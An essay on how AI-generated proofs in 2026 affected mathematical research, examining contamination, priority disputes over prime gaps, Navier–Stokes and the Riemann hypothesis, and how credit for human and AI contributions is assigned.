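In machine learning, contamination already has a technical meaning. A benchmark, which is a set of test questions for comparing AI models, is contaminated if the questions or answers have leaked into a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out, so its score is no longer evidence of ability. The evidential sense closely resembles this with the roles reversed, because a machine's text undermines the evidence of what a person did.

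The two are also linked in practice. Open problems make attractive benchmarks because no answer can have leaked. When a company publishes a solution, it changes the problem for mathematicians and also ends its usefulness as a test of later models, which may train on the solution. The company loses little, since it can move on to the next open problem, but a number theorist who has spent ten years learning sieve methods cannot switch so easily.

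### If Stadlmann had posted a week later

If Stadlmann had posted the same paper on 7 September, OpenAI would probably have already announced 186, given the date on its paper and the release of its model that week. Sharifi's 182 might have been public too. Axiom's 212 probably would not have existed, because it built on her preprint.

Her greatest loss would have been credit. Her bound would have been 54 above OpenAI's, so it would never have been the record. Mackenzie's headline in Science News would have had no human record to mention. Something similar did happen to Song and Yue with their bound of 236.

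If she had not posted on 31 August, the evidence that she worked independently would have been weaker, but by less than one might expect. Someone who had copied from a proof of 186 would have had little reason to stop at 240. Her recursion for the integrals has no counterpart in OpenAI's proof, and OpenAI's reference list gives her paper as forthcoming. The mathematicians she thanks in her preprint could also have confirmed that she had been working on the problem. A suspicious reader would still have noticed that both proofs use her 2025 work and Polymath8b's enlargement of the region. That overlap is innocent, because both were public long before, but she would have had to explain it.

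A week's difference in when she posted would have hardly affected motivation. The case for pushing her method to a better bound weakened on 3 September regardless of her posting date, and probably also when she first heard about OpenAI. A race that ends at 182 gives her less reason to use the more general propositions in her preprint.

OpenAI's proof could not contaminate her finished proof in the intellectual sense, because it could not change how she had found it. But it could have affected her readers. Charton and colleagues studied her framework closely because it was the best one available on 1 September. If OpenAI's proof had come first, they might well have started from that instead, and her way of combining the two kinds of distribution estimate might not have received its first careful development.

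The timing therefore protected her credit, spared her an argument about whether her work was independent, and made her method the state of the art for a few days. But it did little to preserve her or anyone else's reasons to continue. Tao's relief thus seems to be mainly about credit and evidence, and his fear for the future mainly about motivation, which no head start can protect for long.

### A different proof after the AI proof

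Suppose a number theorist proves the bound of 186 in 2028 with a new argument that is short enough to teach and does not use OpenAI's long tables of coefficients.

This person cannot claim to have discovered that 186 is a valid bound. They also knew from the start that a proof for 40-tuples exists, which is useful to know because much of the risk in research is that the statement one is trying to prove is false or out of reach. But if their argument differs enough from OpenAI's, the difference is evidence that they did not copy it, though not that they worked without AI, since they could have asked a model for a different proof.

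Mathematicians have traditionally valued second proofs. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out, in 1896 using complex analysis. In 1949 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found proofs that avoid complex analysis, and Selberg's part in this contributed to his Fields Medal the next year. On prime gaps, Zhang was the first to prove a finite bound, but 梦晨 notes that advanced courses now routinely teach Maynard's different method.

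So a second proof does not inevitably earn less credit than the first. But that credit used to rest on an assumption people made without having to say so, that the person who signed the proof had thought of it. Where readers now doubt this, evidential contamination leads to credit contamination, even among people who value new proofs highly.

The example is weak evidence about the other two senses, because somebody who finds a different proof evidently did not leave the problem and was not stuck on the known approach. For every such person there may be several who never tried, and they will not appear in the literature.

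### The unit-distance rerun

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs at the right scale. In a grid of whole-number points, each point far from the edge has twelve others at distance 5, because $25 = 5^2 + 0^2 = 3^2 + 4^2$ and the signs and order can vary. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns those distances into 1. Replacing 25 with larger numbers that have more such decompositions gives each point more neighbours, and Erdős obtained about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs this way, for some constant $c > 0$. The exponent falls slowly towards 1 as $n$ grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that the maximum is $n^{1+o(1)}$.

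On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI's researchers asked the model whether Erdős was right, and it produced hundreds of pages of argument. The construction starts with a lattice of points in a higher-dimensional space, chosen for its special symmetries, and maps it down to the plane so that many more pairs of points are the same distance apart.

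Anthropic's Claude Mythos also solved the problem later, while working offline. Because OpenAI's solution was already public, the claim that Mythos solved it independently needed an argument. This is a rare case of the evidential sense of "contaminated" being applied to a machine.

A model working offline cannot look up the answer during the run, but the answer may still be in its training data. The argument therefore also needs a training cutoff before 20 May, or some other assurance that the training data left out the solution and the discussion of it. Even with a cutoff, the people who set up the run knew that the conjecture was false, and their knowledge could still have affected the result. A prompt that asks for a counterexample reveals that the conjecture is false, while OpenAI's question about whether Erdős was right did not. They also chose this problem knowing that a model could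 solve it, and if they ran it many times, they knew which attempt to keep.

Each of these can be checked in principle, and more easily for a model than for a person. A company can keep a frozen copy of a model, a list of its training documents and a log of every run, while nobody can produce a complete record of what a mathematician has read or overheard at conferences. But the company usually holds all of this evidence itself and has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

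The other senses of contamination describe effects on people and fit the rerun poorly. A second machine solution will get less attention than the first, but that mainly affects the company's reputation. A model does not lose interest in a problem, and a later proof cannot have determined the approach of a model whose training ended before May.

The unit-distance problem is evidence against the motivational sense as it applies to people. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on the AI result within weeks, and that within days related techniques had solved other important problems. The problem was eighty years old and famous, so if a public AI answer always drove people away, it should have done so here. The most likely explanation is that the solution brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the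 problem before, which gave people something to build on. OpenAI's proof for prime gaps also has a new idea, but much of its gain comes from a large numerical search, and the same model produced the first improvement on it a day later.

### The objection that theorems are true whoever proves them

One could object to Tao that a true theorem cannot be contaminated. Infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, and this was true before anyone proved it. The proof is no less valid because a company published it to advertise a model. Stadlmann's theorem is as true as it was on 31 August, and anyone who wants to work on prime gaps by hand still can.

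Tao would accept nearly all of this. In *Math 2.0*, his slides for an October talk, Tao (2026) stresses that mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct and complete proof, even when they disagree about which mathematics is interesting. The reply is that contamination describes the research situation, not the theorem. A contaminated blood sample is still blood, but a laboratory can no longer use it for the intended test. An open problem likewise has uses besides its answer. People learn a field by attempting it, and they develop methods that turn out to work elsewhere.

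The reply depends on the premise that these other uses matter, which mathematicians have defended at length. Tao writes in the same slides that solving problems is "only a proxy for more valuable long-term goals", and the proxy worked well only while proofs were scarce. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that academic mathematics is about understanding, and that there is also a practical reason not to hand over answers without explanations, since people who lack the understanding cannot work out which answers they need. In their declaration, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) and 24 other Fields medallists call the companies' use of problems as benchmarks "detrimental to the science of mathematics".

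A more serious difficulty is that human solutions change the research situation too. After Zhang's 2013 proof, no one else could be first to prove a finite bound, but nobody called that contamination. 梦晨 reports that Tao remembers the rush to improve Zhang's bound as an early sign of AI benchmark culture, in which time pressure led authors to cut corners in their explanations and checking. He proposed the Polymath project in June 2013 partly to turn that competition into a collaboration. He does not think AI must have this effect, since he cites Erdős problem #1026 as a case where AI helped solve a problem and also improved people's understanding of the field.

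Tao's complaint is therefore partly about racing, which AI makes faster and easier. The evidential sense of "contaminated" depends most on AI. After Zhang's proof, a mathematician with a new argument could still easily persuade colleagues that a person had found it. Mathematicians have some control over the credit sense, because they can decide to reward a second proof that explains more than the first. They have much less control over whether a reader in 2028 can tell who or what found that proof.

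## Priority when a rumour can start an AI race

Mathematicians generally give priority to whoever first makes a complete proof public. That custom suited a time when finding a proof took far longer than writing it up. On Tuesday 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard that someone had solved two of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and set its AI agents to work on every likely candidate. By Saturday they had solved one. Three days later, Tao warned that mathematicians may now have good reason to keep promising ideas to themselves.

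### How mathematicians settle who was first

The standard evidence of priority is a dated public proof. The arXiv server records when an author submits a preprint and keeps every later version, so anyone can check what the paper contained on a given day. An author who has the main argument can safely spend a month checking and rewriting it if a rival would need a year to find the proof, but that delay is reckless if a rival would need four days. The date an author prints on a manuscript is weaker evidence than a server's timestamp. For example, OpenAI's prime gap paper cites a preprint from the day after the date printed on it.

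If two groups post proofs of the same theorem within a few weeks of each other, mathematicians usually call the results independent and let both groups share priority. This is reasonable because nobody could normally hear about a proof, find another and write it up that quickly. OpenAI appealed to this custom when it called Stadlmann's bound "independent concurrent work". But once a company can produce a proof in days, a short gap between two announcements no longer shows that the second group started before it heard about the first group's proof.

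Informal restraint gives some further protection. On 8 September, theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote that a senior mathematician who hears that a colleague's doctoral student is working on a problem has a reason not to step in and solve it. This works partly because the few people who could solve the problem quickly have other things to do. They also know the supervisor and will meet again at conferences or on hiring committees. A company has much less to lose. In the same post, theHigherGeometer complained that a "multibillion dollar company" had heard of a possible solution and put everything it had into the problem.

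Restraint also requires people to say what they are working on, because others can't leave a problem to them without knowing that. This is awkward when the person who needs to be told is the one most able to solve the problem first.

### Tao's argument about rumours and secrecy

Tao's argument of 8 September, in the passage that Willison quoted, has four steps:

1. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can trigger a massive AI effort to solve it.
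2. That effort can succeed before the original project has had time to reach its full potential.
3. Researchers may therefore do better by "no longer sharing any promising research directions with the broader community".
4. If they stop sharing, they will reverse a tradition of open science that goes back centuries, and the field will suffer for a long time.

Tao wrote that "we have now seen" the first two happen, but said only that the incentive to hide ideas "may" now exist. He had just seen the dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations.

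### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. The official problem has four versions, and solving any one of them is enough. Versions A and B ask for a proof that flows always stay smooth, while C and D ask for an example of one that doesn't. In C and D, a smooth outside force may act on the fluid.

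Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent about a year on related questions. Both said the collaboration was personal and did not involve their employers. They started from the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to build a blowup from infinitely many layers, each a harmless flow by itself. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the forces in the separate layers were smooth, but the combined force was too rough for the Clay problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge wanted to make the combined force smooth.

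They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Buckmaster said they used the newer GPT-6 Astra only for writing up and checking. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they obtained blowups with a smooth force for several equations, including the frictionless Euler equations. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof "the most horrendous I have ever read". They wanted several weeks to rewrite it so that people could follow it.

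By the two sides' own accounts, events then went as follows.

| Date | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August | Verify their Euler proof in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears the rumour and starts its agents |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI to explain that the work is theirs and not Anthropic's | The mathematician asks for details, to avoid competing, and offers computing power |
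| 5 September | | Agents find a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first of them started |
| 6 September | Buckmaster has two calls with OpenAI | Completes its Lean check |
| 7 September | Publish their results just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Announces its proof |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company assigned versions A to D of the problem to separate groups of agents and also gave them some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents produced a blowup for the Euler equations without any outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to work from. The group that proved versions C and D had about 10,000 agents. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" on a call with reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution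 overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Both sides agree that OpenAI began after hearing the rumour. They disagree about whether anything else from Buckmaster and Alpöge reached the company or its models. Buckmaster was suspicious as soon as he heard that OpenAI's blowup used a force, because almost nobody else he knew of was taking that route. He doubted that a model would find it within days from the problem statement alone. But versions C and D of the problem statement allow a force, so OpenAI's choice of version is weak evidence that it had more than the rumour.

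OpenAI's full Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, told reporters that OpenAI's Euler proof was totally different from theirs. He denied that OpenAI had used their prompts or proofs to prompt its models. The similarity could have an innocent explanation, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was public and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

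The other possible route was Codex, where Buckmaster had put all the drafts. On 6 September he asked whether OpenAI's model had used those sessions. He was told that it did not look up user data, but says he got no answer about training. Two days later OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the work before it was public. It added that "we cannot rule out that de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though this was unlikely.

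Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* quotes a later, stronger denial from OpenAI that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could have influenced the system in any way, including through training. That period covers the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the year-long project. OpenAI presumably moved from "unlikely" to impossible after checking its records, which outsiders cannot check.

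Buckmaster was careful about this in his first statement, writing that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that "I am not accusing anyone of anything." He was less careful after the announcement. In a post collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), he pointed to the training that began on 28 August and asked whether it was ethical to use a customer's data to scoop that customer. We can't tell from that date what data OpenAI trained the model on.

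Accounts of the two calls also differ. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI first proposed that he publish the Euler result and that it publish Navier–Stokes a day later. It then proposed that he alone write up the Navier–Stokes result, crediting the company's model, and Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge left off because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster refused both offers. OpenAI says it offered simultaneous release and a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority, because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too. Bubeck called the allegations against him "false and inflammatory". He said one option had been for Buckmaster to lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of that rewrite.

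The two results came out 12 hours apart, in nearly the order that Buckmaster had turned down. OpenAI gave the pair priority for the Euler equations with a force and claimed priority for itself on Navier–Stokes. It also said that it did "not intend to claim the Millennium Prize". The company gave up little in the short run by saying so. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that under the Clay Institute's rules, a solution must appear in an approved outlet, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance before the institute considers an award. A company can also turn down the money and still claim to have been first.

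### How well Tao's argument holds up

The Navier–Stokes case is strong evidence that even an inaccurate rumour can start a large AI effort, because OpenAI itself says that a rumour started its own. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace the rumour and found that every version led back to someone at OpenAI. The problem changed as the story spread. In the original version, Claude had apparently proved two conjectures true, one about Navier–Stokes and the other a question in geometry called the Hodge conjecture. The real result came from two people acting privately, and it showed that solutions of the Euler equations can break down.

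Tao inadvertently made the story more believable. On 3 September he had used an AI solution of Navier–Stokes as a hypothetical example, and Glazer listed this among the things that seemed to fit. Tao then had to explain that he knew of no such solution. A writer's prediction that Claude had solved the problem got 3.4 million views over a weekend. eChai Ventures links this prediction to OpenAI learning of Buckmaster's work, but Glazer places the prediction after Tao's example, so it would have been too late to start an effort that began on 1 September.

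OpenAI also had a new model it wanted to test, and the Millennium Prize problems were an obvious choice. It might well have tried them that autumn anyway, in which case the rumour mainly changed the date. A rumour would make more difference to a little-known problem that no company already planned to try, but solving it would also bring less publicity to justify spending millions of dollars. The episode therefore supports Tao's first step for famous problems but provides little evidence about the ones most mathematicians work on.

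His second step, that the AI effort can finish first, is right about speed. OpenAI's agents needed less time for their proof than Buckmaster and Alpöge wanted for their write-up. But such efforts don't always succeed. OpenAI tried all six Millennium Prize problems that were open on 1 September and announced a solution to one. This isn't a fair measure of failure, since OpenAI moved agents off the others when Navier–Stokes looked promising. Still, a researcher whose problem is the subject of a rumour won't necessarily lose the race.

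Losing priority did not end the original project. On 20 November Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed two further results that Buckmaster and Alpöge had obtained with heavy use of AI. With Matei Coiculescu, they had a human-readable proof that the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. The two of them also had a proof of the same for Navier–Stokes, which goes beyond versions C and D, though Tao thought the paper needed more work before it was a proper, professionally written proof. OpenAI's announcement took away their chance to be first with the prize problem and the calm they needed to write well.

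It is less clear that secrecy follows from this. Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept their approach quiet, but word got out anyway. They had also typed their drafts into a tool owned by one of the companies in the race, so full secrecy would have meant giving up some of the AI help that made the work possible. The rumours of 2026 have mostly led people to publish sooner. Stadlmann posted the smallest improvement her method allowed. Buckmaster released an Euler paper that he said "can only be described as AI slop", and apologised for it.

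Rushing makes sense for someone with a nearly complete proof, because posting it secures priority. Someone with only a promising idea earns no priority for the theorem by describing it publicly, and doing so gives whoever has the most computing power a route to follow. If the incentive Tao describes exists, it should be strongest at this early stage, and researchers who respond to it by staying quiet will leave no record to count.

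The case of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa comes closest to testing whether secrecy would help. They published their approach over several years, and two teams using AI then took the last step. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta. Hiding the approach might have given them time to finish, but because they had published, everyone knew the idea was theirs. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. If they had kept the idea to themselves and an AI system had then found it, they would have had neither the theorem nor the recognition. Keeping an idea secret is even riskier for a younger mathematician who needs a job next year.

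Tao's conclusion about open science is therefore plausible but mostly a forecast. So far, the visible damage is to the quality of what people share. When researchers post drafts in a panic, their field is still open in a sense, but authors spend less time explaining their work and readers have to check more of it themselves.

### The Riemann hypothesis in November

On 20 November the same thing happened with the best-known problem in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. Its importance comes from what it implies about primes. In terms of the prime count $\pi(x)$ and its standard estimate $\mathrm{Li}(x)$, the hypothesis is equivalent to

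$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

for some constant $C$ and all $x \ge 2$. The generalized Riemann hypothesis extends this to primes in arithmetic progressions. It doesn't lower the prime gap bound by itself, because the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem already gives similar control on average, and the sieve needs only the average.

Alpöge proved both hypotheses with an internal Claude model. He released a four-page note and, according to IANS (2026), nearly 17.4 million lines of Lean code, but no paper explaining the proof. The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would take about 60,000 pages, after Alpöge admitted his earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke.

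Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo proposes a different proof of the generalized hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote, "It is all human, with no AI." Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been reviewing the work for months. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text and show it to enough people before announcing it. Vakil now asked readers to check the draft, formalize it and fill any small gaps.

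About eight hours after the first post, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find possible problems in the draft, and that he could not guarantee the strategy was right, according to 凤凰网's *Claude称协助证明黎曼猜想后，斯坦福数学家公布纯人类竞争性证明草稿* (2026). In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) gave those AI reports little weight, because ChatGPT often raises serious-sounding objections to errors that are easy to fix, but doubted the proof for other, admittedly second-hand, reasons. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by Masullo's own account, the manuscript is far from ready.

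No public account suggests that a rumour about Masullo prompted Alpöge, who dates the first steps of his argument to early October. November is therefore a test case for how priority rules treat slow work when a fast result arrives for unrelated reasons. The usual rule is harsh, since it gives an author no priority for months of careful private review, and a draft under major revision isn't yet a proof.

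Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post that draws on Scientific American, relays Conrad's view that Masullo and Vakil had "two unpalatable options", disclosing an unfinished paper or watching an AI company claim the credit first. But Alpöge had already announced by the time Vakil posted, so posting could no longer win the race. A better reason to hurry was to show that the human draft was independent of the AI proof, which was plain because the two appeared on the same day and a well-known number theorist had been reading the draft for months. If Masullo had kept to the plan and published a year later, some readers would have wondered how much he had taken from Alpöge's proof or from an AI model.

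### Whether being first still matters

According to theHigherGeometer (2026), some mathematicians responded to the November announcements by saying that "priority is not important now", because there is no distinction in proving a theorem that anyone can get by prompting a commercial AI system. Like Vakil, theHigherGeometer wanted the day's story to be about a human achievement, and contrasted the "merely-a-thousand page" attempt with "something inscrutable" from a company.

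The argument for indifference assumes that "anyone can" get the result. That was largely true of the last step of the prime gap race, where Sharifi beat OpenAI's day-old record using only a publicly available model. Holding a record that is so easy to beat means little. But nobody outside OpenAI could have prompted its Navier–Stokes proof, and nobody outside Anthropic could have used the internal model behind Alpöge's proof. Being first in those cases still shows something, though perhaps mainly that the winner had access to a better model. Persiflage thought Alpöge's success reflected both skill with AI systems and access to better models and more computing, but did not know how much each contributed.

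It is also unclear what someone must do first to earn priority. Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage disagreed, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash, and saw no claim to intellectual credit in the traditional sense. On this view, Alpöge discovered the proof much as someone might find a book on a shelf, although Persiflage later accepted that the comparison gives Alpöge too little credit for his part. Others can now try to understand the proof, and a mathematician who completes a different argument would still deserve praise.

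Writing about Navier–Stokes in *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede give a reason for this by distinguishing an answer from a solution. An answer can be a Lean file that establishes beyond doubt that a statement is true. A solution also has to be a proof that mathematicians can understand and use. Until recently nobody had to say which of the two earned priority, because a person could hardly produce a long, correct proof without understanding its main ideas.

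If priority went to the first intelligible proof, the contest over the Riemann hypothesis would still be open, and the incentive to hurry out unreadable work would be weaker. Such a contest would be harder to judge than one decided by the date on a file, because readers will disagree about when a proof became clear enough, and experts will usually find it clear before students do. AI could still take part, since the Euler proof that Tao called human-readable in November was produced with heavy AI assistance.

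### Newton, Leibniz and Wiles

Tao's tradition of open science is arguably partly a myth. Isaac Newton worked out his version of calculus in the 1660s but published no full account until 1704, twenty years after Gottfried Leibniz began publishing his. In a 1676 letter meant for Leibniz, Newton hid a key statement in an anagram so that he could later prove he had known it. In 1712 a Royal Society committee found in Newton's favour, in a report that he largely wrote himself.

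Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, almost entirely in secret, before he announced a proof in 1993. He had found that even mentioning Fermat attracted too much attention. One view is that mathematicians have long competed and kept secrets, and that OpenAI's actions were an unusually fast version of the same behaviour.

The history shows that secrecy predates AI, but it also supports Tao's fear about the harm secrecy does. The calculus dispute lasted for decades, and historians often blame it for cutting British mathematicians off from better methods on the Continent. Newton's anagram didn't settle it. A modern author could date an unpublished result more reliably by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can recompute from a file but that does not reveal what is in it. A hash of the Lean file from 22 August would have let Buckmaster and Alpöge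 prove the date of their Euler result while they spent September writing, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from solving Navier–Stokes.

Wiles's secrecy worked because his rivals were slow. Few experts thought his approach could succeed, and those who did could not try it in a weekend. When reviewers found a serious gap in his proof in 1993, he had about a year to repair it with Richard Taylor's help. He didn't release the manuscript during that time, although some colleagues thought he should. An author today is unlikely to get such a year, because after a similar announcement a company could set thousands of agents to work on the missing step, or on a different proof, before the author had finished reading the reviewers' comments.

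Computing power also removes a deterrent to chasing rumours. A mathematician who chases one gives up months of their own research and may end up with nothing, whereas OpenAI could chase all the open Millennium Prize problems at once. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes programs that can do this as "instruments of power in scientific research", now concentrated in the hands of AI companies, and calls for democratic oversight of those companies. OpenAI also supplied one of the main tools its competitors were using, an advantage Newton did not have over Leibniz, even with the Royal Society on his side.

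The people and companies in these contests overlap, however. Alpöge works for Anthropic, and he and Buckmaster made most of their progress with commercial models. Alex Gerko, who runs the trading firm XTX Markets and funds a prize for mathematical AI, argued that the same Navier–Stokes result was only a few months away on consumer hardware and an ordinary budget. If he is right, a large company's advantage is only a short head start. That would be little comfort to someone with an unfinished proof, because anyone who heard the next rumour could join the race.

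## Credit for human and AI contributions to a proof

Priority goes to whoever proves a theorem first, but several people can share credit for it, and their credit can keep growing afterward. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement of equal spheres is densest in eight-dimensional space, a problem Cohn had tried to solve for many years. Viazovska has priority and a Fields Medal. Cohn and Noam Elkies also have lasting credit, because her proof completes a method they published in 2003. Cohn calls her solution "obviously a net win for everyone, including me".

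Stadlmann's work is also part of other people's better results. She is less certain to get comparable credit, because anyone who looks up the record will find an AI model's name beside it.

### Idea, proof, computation, checking and explanation

Work on a theorem can earn credit in at least five ways: having the idea that makes a proof possible, turning that idea into a complete argument, running any computation it needs, checking the result, and explaining it well enough for others to use. Mathematicians have had little need to separate these jobs, because the same few people usually did all of them. Mathematics papers mostly list authors alphabetically and do not record who did what, whereas many biology journals print a statement of each author's contribution.

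Stadlmann has the best claim to the idea behind the prime gap bounds of 240 and 212, since Charton and colleagues write that their analytic ideas came from her. OpenAI's proof of 186 contains a new idea, the complementary conditions on its two sums, and the company attributes the proof to GPT-6 Astra.

Stadlmann and Axiom Math's team both did substantial computation. Stadlmann invented a faster mathematical method for evaluating the integrals, which other people can reuse. Axiom's team searched for better parameters on a computer cluster. That also takes skill, but some of the gain from a longer search comes from being able to pay for it.

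OpenAI did more than Stadlmann to make its result checkable, by providing a Lean file and a numerical program. Axiom probably did the most useful explaining, in an appendix that compares its statements with Stadlmann's one by one. Writing such an appendix seldom helps anyone get a job, even though it saves the next reader weeks of work.

### What mathematicians owe Stadlmann for the later bounds

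One rough measure of her share is how much of a later proof would still hold without her work. Very little of the proof of 212 would, and OpenAI's proof of 186 would lose one of its main tools. She therefore deserves a large share of the credit for 212 and, for her 2025 paper, a smaller share of the credit for 186.

This test gives odd answers if taken too far, because almost any idea would eventually have occurred to someone. By that standard, OpenAI deserves little credit for 186 either, since Sharifi needed only a day and a public model to improve on it.

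Stadlmann has no claim to authorship of either company's paper. By custom, people who build on a public preprint have to cite it, and Axiom's team did much more than that. They also named her region the Stadlmann support. Such names can outlast records by decades. For example, most people who use a Maynard sieve today have no reason to remember that his bound on prime gaps was 600.

She still lacks recognition from people who will not read the papers. A hiring committee that looks only at a table of records will see that her bound lasted three days. A citation in OpenAI's reference list will not correct this impression, but her colleagues can do so in letters of recommendation and survey articles.

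### Two declarations on attribution

Mathematicians had started to ask for new rules before this happened. Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and 14 colleagues wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), dated 2 June, which grew out of a conference at Leiden University the previous September. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. In Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, described reaching agreement as "a long, arduous process with a lot of lively discussion".

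Its drafters want every paper to have a section disclosing the software used to produce it, including language models, proof assistants and other mathematical programs. They also ask authors to actively look for the earlier work an AI system drew on. Models often synthesize published mathematics without citing it, so an author who only copies the model's references may miss the real source. If authors cannot trace an idea, they should say so in the paper.

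The drafters say that credit and responsibility belong to people, and that authors "should not" pass either to an automated system. They hold the human authors alone responsible for the correctness of the argument and the completeness of the citations.

OpenAI took a different view two months later. On 1 August it released ten results by an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argued that it would be misleading to name humans as authors of a proof that an AI system had generated entirely. The company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness, but did not claim credit for the arguments.

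Readers use a byline to find out who discovered something and who will answer for it. OpenAI's position gives a more honest account of the discovery, but the Leiden position is more useful when a reader finds a mistake. A paper could satisfy both by naming the people responsible in the byline and explaining in a disclosure section that a model found the proof. The manuscript for 182 comes fairly close. It breaks the Leiden rule by listing a model as its author, but readers can take their questions to Sharifi.

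A byline that names only a company is less helpful. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montréal, objects to manuscripts whose only author is "OpenAI". He thinks the company deliberately kept its mathematicians anonymous to show off the product. If so, the byline hides not only the machine's work but also that of the people who chose the problems and decided which results were fit to publish. A company can correct a paper, but readers have no named person to ask why a lemma is there.

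Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration on 11 September that makes broader criticisms but gives fewer instructions. The medallists write that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work, and that this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". They add that AI-conceived ideas would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them and connect them with the rest of the subject. They see potential in AI and do not ask anyone to stop using it. Their only demand is that mathematicians, the companies and society at large urgently address these issues.

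Tao explained in his introduction that there had been no time to consult as widely as for the Leiden text, which may be why the medallists described the problem and left the remedies for later. Maynard and Pierre Deligne, whose work OpenAI's prime gap proof uses, also signed.

The charge about haste fits the prime gap papers better than the charge about citation. Both companies cite the people whose methods they used, but the authors had only days to compare their results, and Stadlmann was also rushing.

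### Whether anyone can check that no AI was used

Nobody can fully verify the statements that Stadlmann and Masullo worked without AI. Dated notes, old versions of a program and colleagues' memories can show that a person did much of the work, but not that they never asked a model for help with a difficult step. A company's records could show that someone used its model, but proving that an author used no model at all would require records from every provider and from every computer that could run an open model.

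It is also unclear what a "no AI" statement should cover. A mathematician who never uses a chatbot might still get a lemma from a colleague who does. Anyone who now builds on OpenAI's criterion for acceptable moduli is using mathematics from GPT-6 Astra, even if they work through it by hand. The statement reported for Stadlmann is better than a bare "no AI" because it specifies the mathematics, the code and the writing.

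A statement can be useful even if readers can't check it. Mathematicians already accept each other's word that two proofs were independent, or that a co-author contributed. A false statement would be misconduct, and colleagues could act on it if evidence turned up later. A reader who knows the author, or has heard her explain the proof at a blackboard, has more reason to believe the statement.

The reliability of a claim that a paper is free of AI depends on what people gain by lying. Suppose half the papers in a field are free of AI, and nine in ten of their authors say so. If one in ten of the other authors falsely makes the same claim, the probability that a given claim is true is $0.45/(0.45+0.05) = 90\%$. If journals then start to give prizes for AI-free work, and half of the other authors make the claim, the probability falls to $0.45/(0.45+0.25)$, or about 64%. These numbers are invented,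 but in general mathematicians can rely less on the claim when they give more credit for making it.

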